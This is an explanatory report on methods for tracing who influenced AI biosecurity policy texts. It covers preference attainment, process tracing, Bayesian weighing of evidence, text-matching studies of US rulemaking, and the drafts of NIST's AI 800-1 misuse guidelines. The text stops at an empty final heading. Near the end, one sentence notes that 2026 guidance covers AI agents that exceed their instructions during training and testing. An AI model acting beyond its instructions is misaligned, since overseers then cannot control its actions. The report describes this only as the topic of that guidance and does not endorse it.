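# Methods for tracing who influenced AI biosecurity policy texts

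## What it means to trace influence on a policy text

AI biosecurity policy consists of the laws, executive orders, guidance documents and plans through which governments try to stop AI systems from helping anyone make or spread a biological weapon. Those who lobby over these texts include AI developers, makers of synthetic DNA, academic scientists (including some who use AI to design proteins) and biosecurity specialists at think tanks and university institutes. When a text comes out, several of them often take credit for parts of it. Political scientists have spent decades studying how to check such claims, mostly in trade, farming and business regulation, and researchers can apply the same methods to this newer field.

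A typical claim of influence concerns the US AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. One provision would require every institution that receives federal research money to get synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Melissa Hopkins welcomed this as "one of our main recommendations". She also noted that the funding and enforcement elements mirror Executive Order 14292, which President Trump had signed two months earlier, and that this order renewed a funding condition from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. Because the government had already adopted much of the measure, it is unclear whether the center's recommendation mattered.

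Some companies make and ship DNA or RNA to order, using a sequence the customer sends. Synthesis screening means checking that sequence for biosecurity risk and checking who placed the order. AI policies include it because a harmful design on a computer does nothing until someone turns it into physical genetic material. Hopkins distinguishes the worry that language models could increase the number of people able to build a biological weapon from the worry that some specialised biological models could also increase the harm such a weapon does.

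### What counts as influence

An actor has influenced a policy text if the text would have been different without that actor's effort. The difference can be a new sentence, a higher threshold or a deletion. Tracing influence therefore means comparing the published text with a counterfactual, the text officials would have published if the actor had stayed silent. Because the counterfactual text doesn't exist, every tracing method has to estimate what it would have contained.

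The useful unit for the comparison is the provision, meaning one requirement, definition, threshold or exemption. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, explains that whole laws are too coarse because a group that wins on only 20% of the issues may have won on every issue it cared about. He also describes a forum of oil companies that kept the European Union from creating a compensation fund for oil pollution and got decisions moved to the international level, as it wanted. The researcher who studied the case judged the forum not particularly influential because its successes concerned only technical questions. Dür disagrees, and his view seems the better one for AI biosecurity, where a dispute can depend on how one kind of model is defined.

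People use the words access, participation and credit as if they meant influence. Access means that an actor got a meeting. Participation means that it filed a comment or sat on a panel. For instance, the Center for Health Security belongs to a consortium on AI run by the US standards agency NIST and took part in its convening, which establishes only participation. Credit is a claim, by the actor or someone else, that the actor's effort worked.

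Repeated citation can make weak evidence of influence look like proof. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the railroads could make use of the commission. Scholars have repeatedly cited his letter as evidence that the railroads controlled their regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that the letter records only one interested man's prediction. Similarly, an institute's note that it recommended a measure is good evidence of what the institute wanted, but does not by itself show that the institute influenced the policy text.

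Agreement is the hardest of these to keep apart from influence, because researchers often measure influence by it. The technique goes by the name preference attainment, and it measures how far a final text matches what a group asked for, whether or not the group caused the match. In one version, which Dür describes, researchers place the group's ideal policy, the government's starting position and the final position on a single scale and calculate:

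score = |ideal − starting position| − |ideal − final position|

Suppose a group wants a screening rule with a strictness of 80 on a 100-point scale. The first draft is at 30, which is 50 points from the group's position, and the final text is at 60, which is 20 points away. The score is 50 − 20 = 30. It would be the same whether the group persuaded the officials or a laboratory accident abroad frightened them into making the rule stricter.

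Andrea Pritoni, a political scientist, recommends defining influence as a degree of preference attainment, meaning how closely the outcome matches what an actor wanted. A researcher can score hundreds of issues this way and can detect secret lobbying by its results, but the method also counts coincidence as success. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success also change with whether the analyst considers the reversion point, the policy that would stand if no new text passed. The method can understate influence as well. Dür cites an exercise on the 1992 climate convention that ranked actors by how near the outcome came to their positions. The United States scored substantially below the European Union and Japan, and he suspects that the method penalised it for holding an extreme position, however far it had moved the outcome.

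Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, define regulatory capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They call the fact that a rule serves an industry well "deeply insufficient" to establish capture, since a mistake, bureaucratic drift or coincidence could have the same result. They observe that generations of studies have found agency decisions that correlate with industry wishes, but that few of those studies could rule out other causes, such as ordinary representation or an overlap between the industry's interest and the public's.

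Influence is a milder charge than capture, because a group can influence a text for the better. A researcher can therefore test for influence without first settling what the public interest is. But the researcher still has to meet one part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, by showing that the group took action effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

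### The explanations that compete with influence

Five other explanations can account for a match between what a group asked for and what a government published.

The group and the government may have drawn on a common source. The Action Plan also calls for testbeds, which are controlled settings for trying out AI systems. Hopkins endorses them and mentions that a national security commission recommended testbeds in its final report and that Executive Order 14110 contained a similar provision. Anyone who had read those documents could have written the plan's sentence on testbeds.

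Officials may have copied the government's own earlier text. This is the obvious rival explanation in the screening case, and a strong one, because drafters reuse language that has already passed legal review. But the same institute may have helped shape that earlier order, in which case the researcher has to trace influence on the order too.

Officials may have agreed with a group before it contacted them. A drafter who has worried about mail-order DNA for years doesn't need a group's letter to address it. But Dür notes that groups can also affect who gets appointed, and a researcher who looks only for officials changing their minds will miss this influence.

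If four organisations requested a provision and any one request would have been enough, removing one organisation leaves the text unchanged. By a strict counterfactual test, none of the four had influence, even though together they did. In such cases the claim should be about the coalition, and it may be impossible to assign a share to any single member. When groups oppose each other, one may fight hard just to stop a text from getting worse from its point of view, and a comparison of drafts will then show no change.

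The last rival is anticipation. Officials may leave something out of a first draft because they know who would object. Dür's example is European farm policy, where the Commission probably weighs the reaction of the farm lobbies before it proposes any reform. Anticipation counts as influence under an older definition that Dür quotes, a causal relation between an actor's preferences and the outcome, but not under a definition that requires effort, unless the officials' expectation came from earlier lobbying. Political scientists have begun to measure anticipation directly. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) surveyed interest group leaders in eight European polities and included organisations that hardly lobbied, to see how far such groups got what they wanted anyway. Anticipation is hard to see in a public record, because a company that is content with a draft has little reason to write a long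 comment on it.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive, but in a 2019 addendum he accepted that they may coincide or include one another. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, suggest writing out the mixtures as separate hypotheses: mostly the comment, mostly the earlier order, or both about equally.

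### Four methods

The easiest method is to compare wording. A researcher, usually with software, looks for text reuse, meaning passages in a policy text that match passages in an earlier document. Matches show that the texts are similar, and the documents' dates show which came first. Across thousands of documents, matches can also be evidence of whose language tends to appear in rules. For a single provision, they rarely show that one document influenced the other, because both could have drawn on a common source, unless the wording is so unusual that two people would hardly have arrived at it separately.

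Process tracing means testing rival explanations of one outcome against dated evidence about each step that led to it. Dür cites as an example Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a business group, and the Single European Act of the 1980s. Cowles showed that the group had access to the key decision-makers, that its ideas reappeared in their decisions, and that its campaign coincided with the revival of European integration. Process tracing can support the claim that a particular effort probably produced a particular change. But each case takes a lot of evidence, and lobbying behind closed doors leaves gaps, which a strict researcher may wrongly read as proof that nothing happened.

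Interviews with people who drafted or lobbied on a text can reveal what nobody wrote down, especially the reasons for a choice. They support claims about motive and sequence if other evidence agrees, because the people who know most also have the most reason to distort their account. Lobbyists exaggerate their influence to please their members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, while officials like to deny that anyone swayed them. Dür reports that in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complain that they are weak and the other side is powerful. People also remember events as more orderly than they were.

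Freedom-of-information laws let members of the public request government documents, including emails, meeting notes and letters that no one meant to publish. These records are good evidence of who told officials what, and when. They are evidence of an effect on the policy text only where an official wrote down a reaction, or where successive drafts survive alongside the letters.

Dür advises combining methods because process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. He concedes that this does not settle what to do when the methods disagree.

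### Weighing a piece of evidence

Process tracers treat evidence as a test of an explanation and sort it by what passing or failing that test would imply. Collier describes four such tests. The examples in the table all use the claim that an institute's comment produced a provision.

| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | The institute's staff met the drafting office that spring |
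| Hoop | Survives, without confirmation | Drops out | The comment reached the office before the provision entered the draft |
| Smoking gun | Strong confirmation | Somewhat weaker, but survives | A drafter's email forwards the comment and tells a colleague to insert its language |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmation, and the rivals drop out | Drops out | A full run of dated drafts and emails shows the comment as the only source |

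In social science, a single piece of evidence is rarely doubly decisive. Researchers more often reach that standard by using hoop tests to rule out rival explanations one at a time while gathering weaker evidence for the one that remains.

The label on a test depends on background knowledge. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a horse trainer is found dead with a surgical knife. The knife is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse if carrying one is extraordinary in that setting, but only a straw in the wind if it is a little unusual. How strongly a phrase shared by two policy documents counts as evidence likewise depends on how many other documents contain it, which the researcher has to find out.

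Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, replaces the labels with a matter of degree. For two competing explanations it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times more probable one explanation is than the other before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the same ratio after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence does not help choose between them.

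In this example, the plan and all the numbers are invented. The plan has a screening provision that its drafters either took from an institute's comment or copied from an earlier executive order. The earlier order makes copying more likely at the outset, so the prior odds that the provision came from the comment are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%.

A researcher then finds that the comment and the plan share a distinctive-looking phrase. If the comment was the source, the chance of such a match is perhaps 60%. But the institute and others had borrowed the phrase from the earlier order, so the chance of a match is still 50% if the drafters never opened the comment. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, which raises the odds from 0.33 to 0.4 and the probability from 25% to about 29%.

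The next piece of evidence is an email, dated the day before the provision first appears in a draft, in which one drafter forwards the comment to another and asks for its paragraph to be included. Even if the comment was the source, the chance of such an email surfacing is low, say 20%, because people talk in person and agencies withhold records. If the drafters were copying the earlier order, the chance is perhaps 0.5%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 40, which raises the odds from 0.4 to 16 and the probability to 94%. A sceptic who had started at odds of 1 to 20 would end at about 71%.

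If the researcher had looked for an email and found none, the ratio would have been 0.8 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.8, and the probability would have fallen only from 29% to 24%. The drop is small because most emails that would prove influence never become public.

The answer also depends on which rival explanation the researcher has in mind. Fairfield and Charman warn against testing a hypothesis against the mere claim that it is false, and give a murder case as an example. A suspect's glove at the scene is strong evidence of guilt if the alternative culprit is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if it is a bitter former spouse with access to the suspect's belongings. In the imaginary plan, a DNA synthesis company might have sent a nearly identical request in the same week and persuaded the drafters, who then used the institute's paragraph because it was better written. The email might be only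 twice as likely under the institute's explanation as under the company's. It would then rule out the earlier order as an explanation but barely help the researcher choose between the institute and the company.

Each new likelihood ratio has to account for the evidence already counted. If the email quotes the shared phrase, for example, the phrase match is no longer separate evidence. Fairfield and Charman admit that the numbers are partly arbitrary, so they suggest that researchers may report likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting odds. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, thinks the logic is valuable even to people who never fill in a number. Most claims about AI biosecurity texts will have to rely on the informal version, which means asking how surprising each document would be if a specific rival explanation were true.

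### The paper trail behind each kind of text

How much of this evidence exists depends heavily on the kind of document. The table gives the usual position in the United States.

| Kind of text | Public draft | Outside views on record | Official reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | Yes | Yes, as public comments | Yes, with answers to significant comments |
| Guidance draft | Yes | Often | Sometimes, with no general duty to answer |
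| Bill | Yes, in successive versions | In part: hearings and some letters | In part: committee reports and debates |
| Request for information | Normally none | Often, as published responses | No duty to reply to each response |
| Executive order | None | Rarely | A short statement of purpose |

Federal rules leave the fullest record because of notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public and must answer the significant ones. Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, note that an agency's explanation of its final rule sometimes identifies specific letters that influenced it. Recent work has found that comments frequently change rules, though some earlier scholars suspected that agencies included these acknowledgements for show.

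Libgober and Rashin coded 300 comments on 30 rules from six financial agencies and found that about 80% offered only information, such as data or statements of a group's position, while threats of lawsuits or of trouble in Congress were rare. If biosecurity comments resemble these, a researcher should look for facts or arguments that passed from a letter into a rule, more than for signs of pressure. An agency may also have talked with companies for months before it published a proposal, and the comment file will not include those conversations.

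Guidance that isn't legally binding can leave a good trail when an agency publishes a draft, the comments on it and a second draft. A researcher can then see what changed and who asked for it, but often has to guess why the agency made the change. Legislatures date each amended version of a bill, so a researcher can place a deletion between two known dates. The conversations that led to the deletion stay private unless someone releases a letter or talks about them.

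A request for information (RFI) is a government call for views that normally comes without a draft text. It may produce an archive of thousands of recommendations, but there is no earlier version to compare with the final document, so without other evidence, a match between a response and the result shows little more than agreement. The public generally sees an executive order only after the president has signed it. Drafts circulate inside the government, and outsiders who saw them may have promised not to discuss them, so researchers have to rely on interviews, leaks and any records they can get through access requests.

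## Measuring borrowed wording across thousands of US rules

Software can compare a federal rule's draft, the public comments on it and the final text to find wording that appears in the comments and the final text but not in the draft. Most early studies using this method covered tens or hundreds of rules, while newer ones cover thousands. None of them is about biosecurity, but they show how often agencies borrow commenters' language, how many mistakes the software makes, and what sort of commenter tends to get its wording adopted.

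Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled the biggest collection in *DOCKET*: 42.3 million public comments, 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. They mainly wanted to test whether language models can stand in for human commenters. This first required matching comments to specific parts of the rules, so the paper is also the largest trial so far of text matching as a way of studying influence.

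### Preparing the texts

Researchers first split each rule into provisions, because a match somewhere in a document of several hundred pages is weak evidence about any one requirement. Spangher and colleagues used a language model to extract every obligation, permission, prohibition, condition and exception. For example, it extracted four provisions from a short notice closing part of the Eagle River in Alaska: nobody may enter, the area is permanently closed, authorised people are exempt, and an army commander enforces the closure. The model found 301,892 provisions in the proposed rules and 374,026 in the final ones. A second model split the comments into 13.6 million claims.

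This way of dividing a rule leaves out the agency's reasons, which many commenters criticize. If a comment led an agency to rewrite its justification but keep the requirement, a count of changed provisions would show no effect.

An advocacy group may persuade 50,000 people to send the same form letter, so counting every copy would measure the size of its mailing list. Spangher and colleagues used a technique called MinHash, which makes a compact fingerprint of the short word sequences in each comment and groups comments whose fingerprints nearly match. Each group then counts once. In one snapshot, this reduced 10.8 million comments to 7.9 million groups. The 424 largest groups held a fifth of all the comments, and a single campaign about national monuments accounted for roughly 98,000. The technique fails when a campaign rewords every letter, as more campaigns now do, because the copies then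 look like independent opinions.

The most important step in measuring influence is excluding wording that was already in the proposed rule. Commenters quote the proposed rule to discuss it, and the agency keeps much of it in the final rule, so comparing comments directly with the final rule would credit commenters with the agency's own words. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by counting only phrases that appear in both the comment and the final rule but not in the proposed rule.

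### Shared phrases and alignment scores

The simplest test looks for exact runs of words. Carpenter and colleagues break each document into overlapping ten-word phrases and count the words in the phrases that match exactly. Two writers rarely produce the same ten words in a row by chance, so the test has few false positives. But it misses a lot of borrowed wording, because changing one word in the middle of a sentence breaks the run.

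Local alignment can match passages despite small edits. Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published the standard algorithm in 1981 to compare biological sequences, and it works equally well on words. It lines up two texts, adds points for each matching word, and subtracts points for mismatched words and for gaps, where one text has a word the other lacks. The alignment can start and stop anywhere in either text, and the algorithm returns the stretch with the highest score.

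In an invented example, a comment proposes that suppliers "must verify the legal identity of every new customer before shipping any order", and the final provision requires that a supplier "shall verify the identity of each new customer before shipping any order". Each match adds 2 points, and each mismatch or gap subtracts 1.

| Comment | verify | the | legal | identity | of | every | new | customer | before | shipping | any | order |
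|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | verify | the | (gap) | identity | of | each | new | customer | before | shipping | any | order |
| Points | +2 | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Running score | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

The ten matches add 20 points, and the mismatch and the gap subtract one each, for a score of 18. The best alignment begins at "verify" because also pairing "must" with "shall" would subtract a point. A test for shared ten-word phrases would find nothing here because the longest unbroken run of matching words is six.

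Now suppose the draft had already said that a supplier "shall screen each new customer before shipping any order". The only new words in the final provision would be "verify the identity of". Aligning them with the comment gives a score of 7, from four matches minus one point for "legal". Most of the original 18 points came from words that the agency had written first.

A high score can also come from stock legal language. The phrase "in accordance with the requirements of this section" would score 16 points, nearly as many as the whole invented sentence about customers. Researchers therefore remove such boilerplate or give common words less weight. Scores also depend on the penalties researchers choose. If the penalty for a mismatch or a gap were 5 points instead of 1, the best alignment in the first example would shrink to the last six words and score 12. No score is evidence by itself,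 so a researcher has to compare it with scores for documents that could not have influenced each other.

### Matching by meaning

Exact-phrase matching and alignment will not connect "know your customer" with "confirm who placed the order". To catch paraphrase, Spangher and colleagues compare meaning in three stages, each needing more computation than the last. First, an embedding model turns every provision, claim and agency reply into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the software retrieves the nearest candidates. A cross-encoder, a small model that processes both passages together, then scores how likely they are to match. Every pair that scores above 0.20 goes to gpt-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, for the final decision. This produced about 494,000 links between a commenter's claim and a provision of a final rule.

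The cross-encoder reached an F1 score of 0.69 on 2,982 pairs held back for testing, against 0.49 for the embeddings alone. F1 combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches that the model finds. If both shares were 0.69, about three in ten reported matches would be wrong, and the model would miss about three in ten true ones. The low cut-off of 0.20 sends doubtful pairs to gpt-5-mini, which can discard false matches but cannot recover pairs it never receives.

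The model's F1 score was between 0.73 and 0.81 at four agencies, including the aviation regulator and the workplace safety regulator, and below 0.1 at six others, including the Food and Drug Administration. Those six each had between 1 and 25 true matches to test on, so their low scores are unreliable. The model was trained on labels from gpt-5-mini, so it will tend to repeat gpt-5-mini's mistakes.

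The DOCKET pipeline did better when tested against outside evidence. In its 2017 proceeding on net neutrality, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) unusually cited individual comments by their ID numbers, and a researcher had already extracted about 1,200 links between the commission's replies and the comments it cited. The pipeline found 88% of them. It also proposed about nine times as many further links, some of them presumably to comments the commission had answered as a group. The test validates the matching of replies to comments, which is easier than tying a comment to a change in the rule.

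Small changes to the judging model's prompt had large effects. On 274 pairs from the same proceeding, gpt-5-mini at first matched the known answers only 67% of the time, because it treated an agency's reply as unrelated to a comment that took the opposite side. Adding an explanation that a reply can address both supporters and opponents raised agreement to 96%.

### How often final rules contain commenters' words

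To measure uptake, Spangher and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs, each matching a claim from a comment with a final provision that the pipeline had linked to it. After the draft, the agency had modified the provision in 800 pairs and added it in the other 200. The researchers had gpt-5-mini sort the pairs into four classes. "Direct uptake" means that the final rule contains specific phrasing from the comment that was absent from the draft. "Responsive" means that the agency dealt with the same concern in its own words. The other two classes are for pairs whose texts only share a topic and pairs in which the agency rejected the suggestion.

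Among modified provisions, 10.8% of pairs were direct uptake and another 11.8% were responsive. Among added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%. Over the whole sample, about 35% of pairs shared only a topic, and in another 35% the agency had rejected the suggestion.

These percentages are shares of pairs that the software had already linked, so they leave out claims that matched nothing in the final rule. Spangher and colleagues write that agencies adopt commenters' wording 11–26% of the time when they rewrite provisions. But the 26% is not a share of added provisions, because one provision can belong to many pairs if many people commented on it, and the sample leaves out changes that no comment matched. The larger figure is based on 200 pairs, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 20% to 32%.

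The 10.8% also leaves out provisions that agencies kept or dropped, so it describes a small part of what happens to a draft. Spangher and colleagues could trace about 163,000 proposed provisions into final rules. Agencies kept 80,246 of them unchanged, deleted 70,279 and modified 12,466, which is less than 8%. The total of 42.3 million comments is also much larger than the set that the software matched. About 30.6 million went to the FCC, and Spangher and colleagues have not yet run the general matching on its comment files, or on those of the US securities regulator and three other agencies.

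Spangher and colleagues had an annotator check 70 pairs by hand without seeing the model's labels. The model had called 51 of them direct uptake, and the other 19 were distractors from the other classes. The annotator confirmed 80% of the 51 as language taken from the comment, or 86% with close paraphrases included. The annotator also found borrowed language in most of the distractors, and the researchers conclude that the model does not inflate the uptake rate. That may be right, but the shared words were highlighted on the page, which could have encouraged a generous reading. Finding borrowed language in most of the distractors also means that the boundary between the classes is unclear, and the true rate could be well above the published one.

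Other checks give reasons for caution. When gpt-5-mini sorted the modified provisions by type of change, it classified 24% as pairs of provisions on different topics and 39% as having only cosmetic edits or clearer definitions. The main text reports that annotators validated 50 labels at each of eleven steps with 95% accuracy, but the appendix describes one person who checked about ten per step while seeing the model's label. The appendix also lists the step linking claims to final provisions as still to be checked, and the uptake rates depend on that step.

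The strongest support for the measure comes from the agencies' own replies to comments. The final rule took up a comment's wording 74% of the time when the agency wrote that it agreed with the comment, and 2.6% of the time when it disagreed. The uptake label would not follow the agencies' stated positions so closely if it were mostly noise.

Even a close match in wording can mislead about who caused what. One of the eight strongest cases concerns restricted airspace. A commenter wrote that it would be active "less than 36 days a year" and argued that a temporary flight restriction would therefore suit better. The final rule kept the restricted area despite this argument but capped its use at 36 days a year. The commenter seems to have been repeating a figure already in circulation, so the agency may have taken it from the same source. The comment may still have prompted the agency to add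 the cap, but the wording alone cannot show whether it did.

### Who gets their wording in

Carpenter and colleagues studied the rules that seven financial regulators wrote under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking reform of 2010. They collected 264,709 comments and linked 52,672 to 5,869 organisations whose wealth they could measure. Richer organisations were more likely to comment. Non-profits that commented had average assets of about $98 million, compared with $9 million for those that did not. Among commercial banks, 12% commented, compared with 2% of credit unions.

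Among those that commented, richer banks and publicly traded companies also shared more new wording with the final rules, though the pattern was less clear for non-profits. Much of the advantage seems to come from how the comments were written. Each extra legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more words shared with the final rule, and every ten extra technical terms with about one more. Campaign donations and declared lobbying spending explained little. Carpenter and colleagues did not treat these associations as proof of causation, since a comment and a rule may both copy a third document, and an unmeasured trait might make a firm both rich and persuasive.

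Their measure favours commenters who supply replacement text. Such a commenter can score in the hundreds of words, while one who describes a problem convincingly but leaves the drafting to officials may score nothing. The highest score went to a comment that the law firm White & Case prepared for the US Chamber of Commerce and others on a whistleblower rule. It included a marked-up copy of the draft, and the regulator adopted several of the edits. Commenters don't need to be wealthy to score highly, though. The five highest scorers included Occupy the SEC, an advocacy group that asked the regulator to extend trading limits from banks to their senior employees, and the regulator did so.

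Dwidar and Thomas, in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, tested whether former officials, who know what an agency can use, write the most effective comments. They studied 50 national interest groups that sent 1,849 comments on 1,674 proposed rules between 2000 and 2016. Of the 749 lobbyists they identified as working for the groups, 56% had held federal jobs. They measured influence with plagiarism software, which counted words in shared phrases of at least six words after they had removed small words such as "before" and "any". Six remaining words can span ten or more in the original, so the test is stricter than it sounds, and the invented pair above would score zero. They also measured each comment's overlap with the draft and controlled for it statistically instead of deleting the draft's wording.

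Dwidar and Thomas found no link between the share of a group's lobbyists who were former officials and the group's overlap with final rules. They read this as evidence that hiring such lobbyists "has no bearing" on success, but the data can't establish that. Their models use 610 observations from 50 groups, and only 49 of the lobbyists had come from a federal agency, so they could have missed a modest effect. They also suggest that former officials may be most useful before the agency publishes a draft, when there is no comment file to search.

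Dwidar and Thomas also found no significant link between a group's revenue and its influence, which seems to conflict with the results of Carpenter and colleagues. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Dwidar and Thomas held comment length constant, and longer comments had more influence. If money increases influence mainly by paying for long, detailed comments, controlling for length would hide most of its effect.

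Public pressure campaigns need a different measure because a postcard has no wording for an agency to borrow. *Policy Influence*, by Carpenter's co-author Devin Judge-Lord, studies organised letter-writing. He groups comments into lobbying coalitions and, for a random sample of rules, codes by hand whether each coalition got the outcome it wanted. Coalitions that mobilised more members of Congress were more successful, but he found little evidence that mass campaigns directly increased success. Legislators tended to side with business-led coalitions, while public interest groups ran most of the campaigns. He adds that groups may decide whether to launch a campaign based on their chances of winning, as they see them, which would distort the comparison. Hand-coding can credit a coalition that won by persuasion or by getting text deleted, but it is a form of preference attainment and has the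 same difficulty showing that lobbying caused the outcome.

In Love's study of 854 rules, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. This matters especially for the study of Dodd-Frank rules, because Carpenter and colleagues count matches in the preamble, where an agency explains its reasons and answers comments, as well as in the rule itself. A letter that an agency quotes at length in order to reject it therefore earns a high score. Dwidar and Thomas examined the same problem by cutting the agency's replies out of 58% of their final rules, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.98. That is reassuring about rankings within their sample, but a researcher still has to read the rule to learn whether a particular shared phrase is in a requirement or in a reply rejecting a comment.

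### Changes that leave nothing to match

Text matching is most likely to miss influence when an agency deletes a provision. If a company persuades an agency to drop a reporting duty, the final rule has no text for the company's letter to match. Agencies deleted about 43% of the proposed provisions in the DOCKET comparison, and regulated firms often want requirements removed. Carpenter and colleagues did catch one such case, in which the rating agency Standard & Poor's asked the securities regulator to drop a duty to track debts whose ratings had been withdrawn. The regulator dropped it and cited the letter in its explanation. The matching text was in that explanation, so the method would have missed the deletion if the regulator had not discussed it.

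A researcher could also use DOCKET's roughly one million links between claims and proposed provisions to test whether provisions that drew objections were deleted more often than others. But software can mistake a heavily rewritten provision for one deletion and one addition. DOCKET's similar totals, 70,279 deleted provisions and 71,857 added ones, suggest this may have happened. If so, some of the "added" provisions counted in the 26% uptake rate are old provisions that were reworded.

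Phrase matching misses paraphrases. Models that compare meaning catch them, but they also find more candidates, each of which is weaker evidence of influence. Two people can easily have the same idea independently, especially in a small field such as biosecurity.

Finally, comparing texts cannot detect a requirement that officials dropped after private meetings but before publishing the draft, because neither the draft nor the final rule contains it. Dwidar and Thomas also excluded comments that aimed to block a rule entirely, because without a final rule they had no text to compare. Agencies formally withdrew fewer than 2% of the proposed rules in their data, so this exclusion has little effect on their averages, but in a single case it could hide all of the influence.

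### Using the method on AI biosecurity texts

DOCKET's coverage is weak for the agencies that matter most for AI and biology. It has 18 comments from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, and none are linked to a final rule. NIST, the standards agency, received 72,271 comments in the period, but the pipeline could extract usable text from only 43% of them, the lowest share of any agency listed. Spangher and colleagues explain that the unusable records mostly have no text of their own or consist only of an attachment. Companies and institutes commonly send their views as an attached letter, so the missing comments may well include many that a study of influence would need. The collection also excludes comments available only through freedom-of-information requests, and these comments tend to concern national security or confidential business information.

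Even perfect coverage would not help much, because governments have issued few AI biosecurity texts as formal rules. NIST published 11 final rules in the ten years that DOCKET covers, and it does most of its AI work through voluntary guidance. The White House science office, which has led much of the federal policy on DNA synthesis, is not among the 44 agencies. The method would have more material if a screening requirement went through notice and comment at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service, which together regulate laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. DOCKET has usable text for more than 80% of the comments submitted to each.

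Applying the published rates to a single biosecurity case would be a mistake. For example, 26% is not a sound starting probability that a new provision came from an institute's comment found beside it. That figure describes pairs that software had already linked, in fields such as aviation and health insurance. All of those pairs came from notice-and-comment rulemaking, which does not apply to executive orders or action plans.

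These techniques work on a handful of documents as well as on thousands. A researcher can align one institute's letter with one policy text in an afternoon, then search earlier orders, reports and rival letters for the same phrase. Most requests for information come without a draft policy, so the researcher can't exclude wording that was already in a draft. A phrase that an institute copied from an old executive order can then look like the institute's own contribution when it appears in the new policy.

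## NIST's misuse guidelines for AI models: a draft, public comments and a second draft

NIST's voluntary guidelines, numbered AI 800-1, are one of the few AI biosecurity texts with a public earlier draft. NIST published a draft in July 2024, collected comments and published a much longer draft in January 2025. The new material includes 16 pages on chemical and biological misuse, almost as many as the entire July draft had without its endnotes.

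The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, wrote both drafts under Executive Order 14110. They cover "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that are good, or could easily become good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's first example is helping non-experts make or use weapons, including biological ones. The guidelines are voluntary and advise developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic on how to anticipate, measure and reduce deliberate misuse.

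### Two rounds of comments

The institute released the July draft on the 26th, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation on draft guidelines* gives 9 September as the closing date. Commenters sent their letters by e-mail. A notice at the front of the July draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), said the letters were subject to freedom-of-information requests. NIST does not seem to have published them as a set. Its announcement of the January draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, credits "more than 70 industry, academic, and civil society experts" but does not name them or mention a file of their letters.

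The seventy experts may have sent far fewer than seventy letters, because one letter can have several authors. For example, Schuett, Williams and three colleagues wrote a single letter, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford.

Several organisations posted their first-round letters themselves. Two speak for industry. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade group of nearly 400 companies, wrote to the institute's director on the day comments closed. The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies and universities that promotes open AI models. Most of the others are policy groups, such as GovAI, the Center for AI Policy and the Federation of American Scientists (*Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document*). None of these organisations sells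 synthetic DNA, designs proteins or works mainly on biosecurity.

A dedicated biosecurity group did comment in the second round, which ran until 15 March 2025 and also accepted comments through the government's public website. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is dated 15 March, two months after the biology appendix became public, so the letter can't have influenced the appendix. Nor can the second-round letters from the Institute for Security and Technology (2025) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025).

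These letters could have shaped only a third version, and there is no sign of one. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), updated in March 2026, still describes just two drafts and calls the project active as of August 2025. A news site's update is weak evidence, but NIST's more recent guidance doesn't contradict it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers AI agents that exceed their instructions during training and testing, rather than people misusing a model.

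### The changes that concern biology

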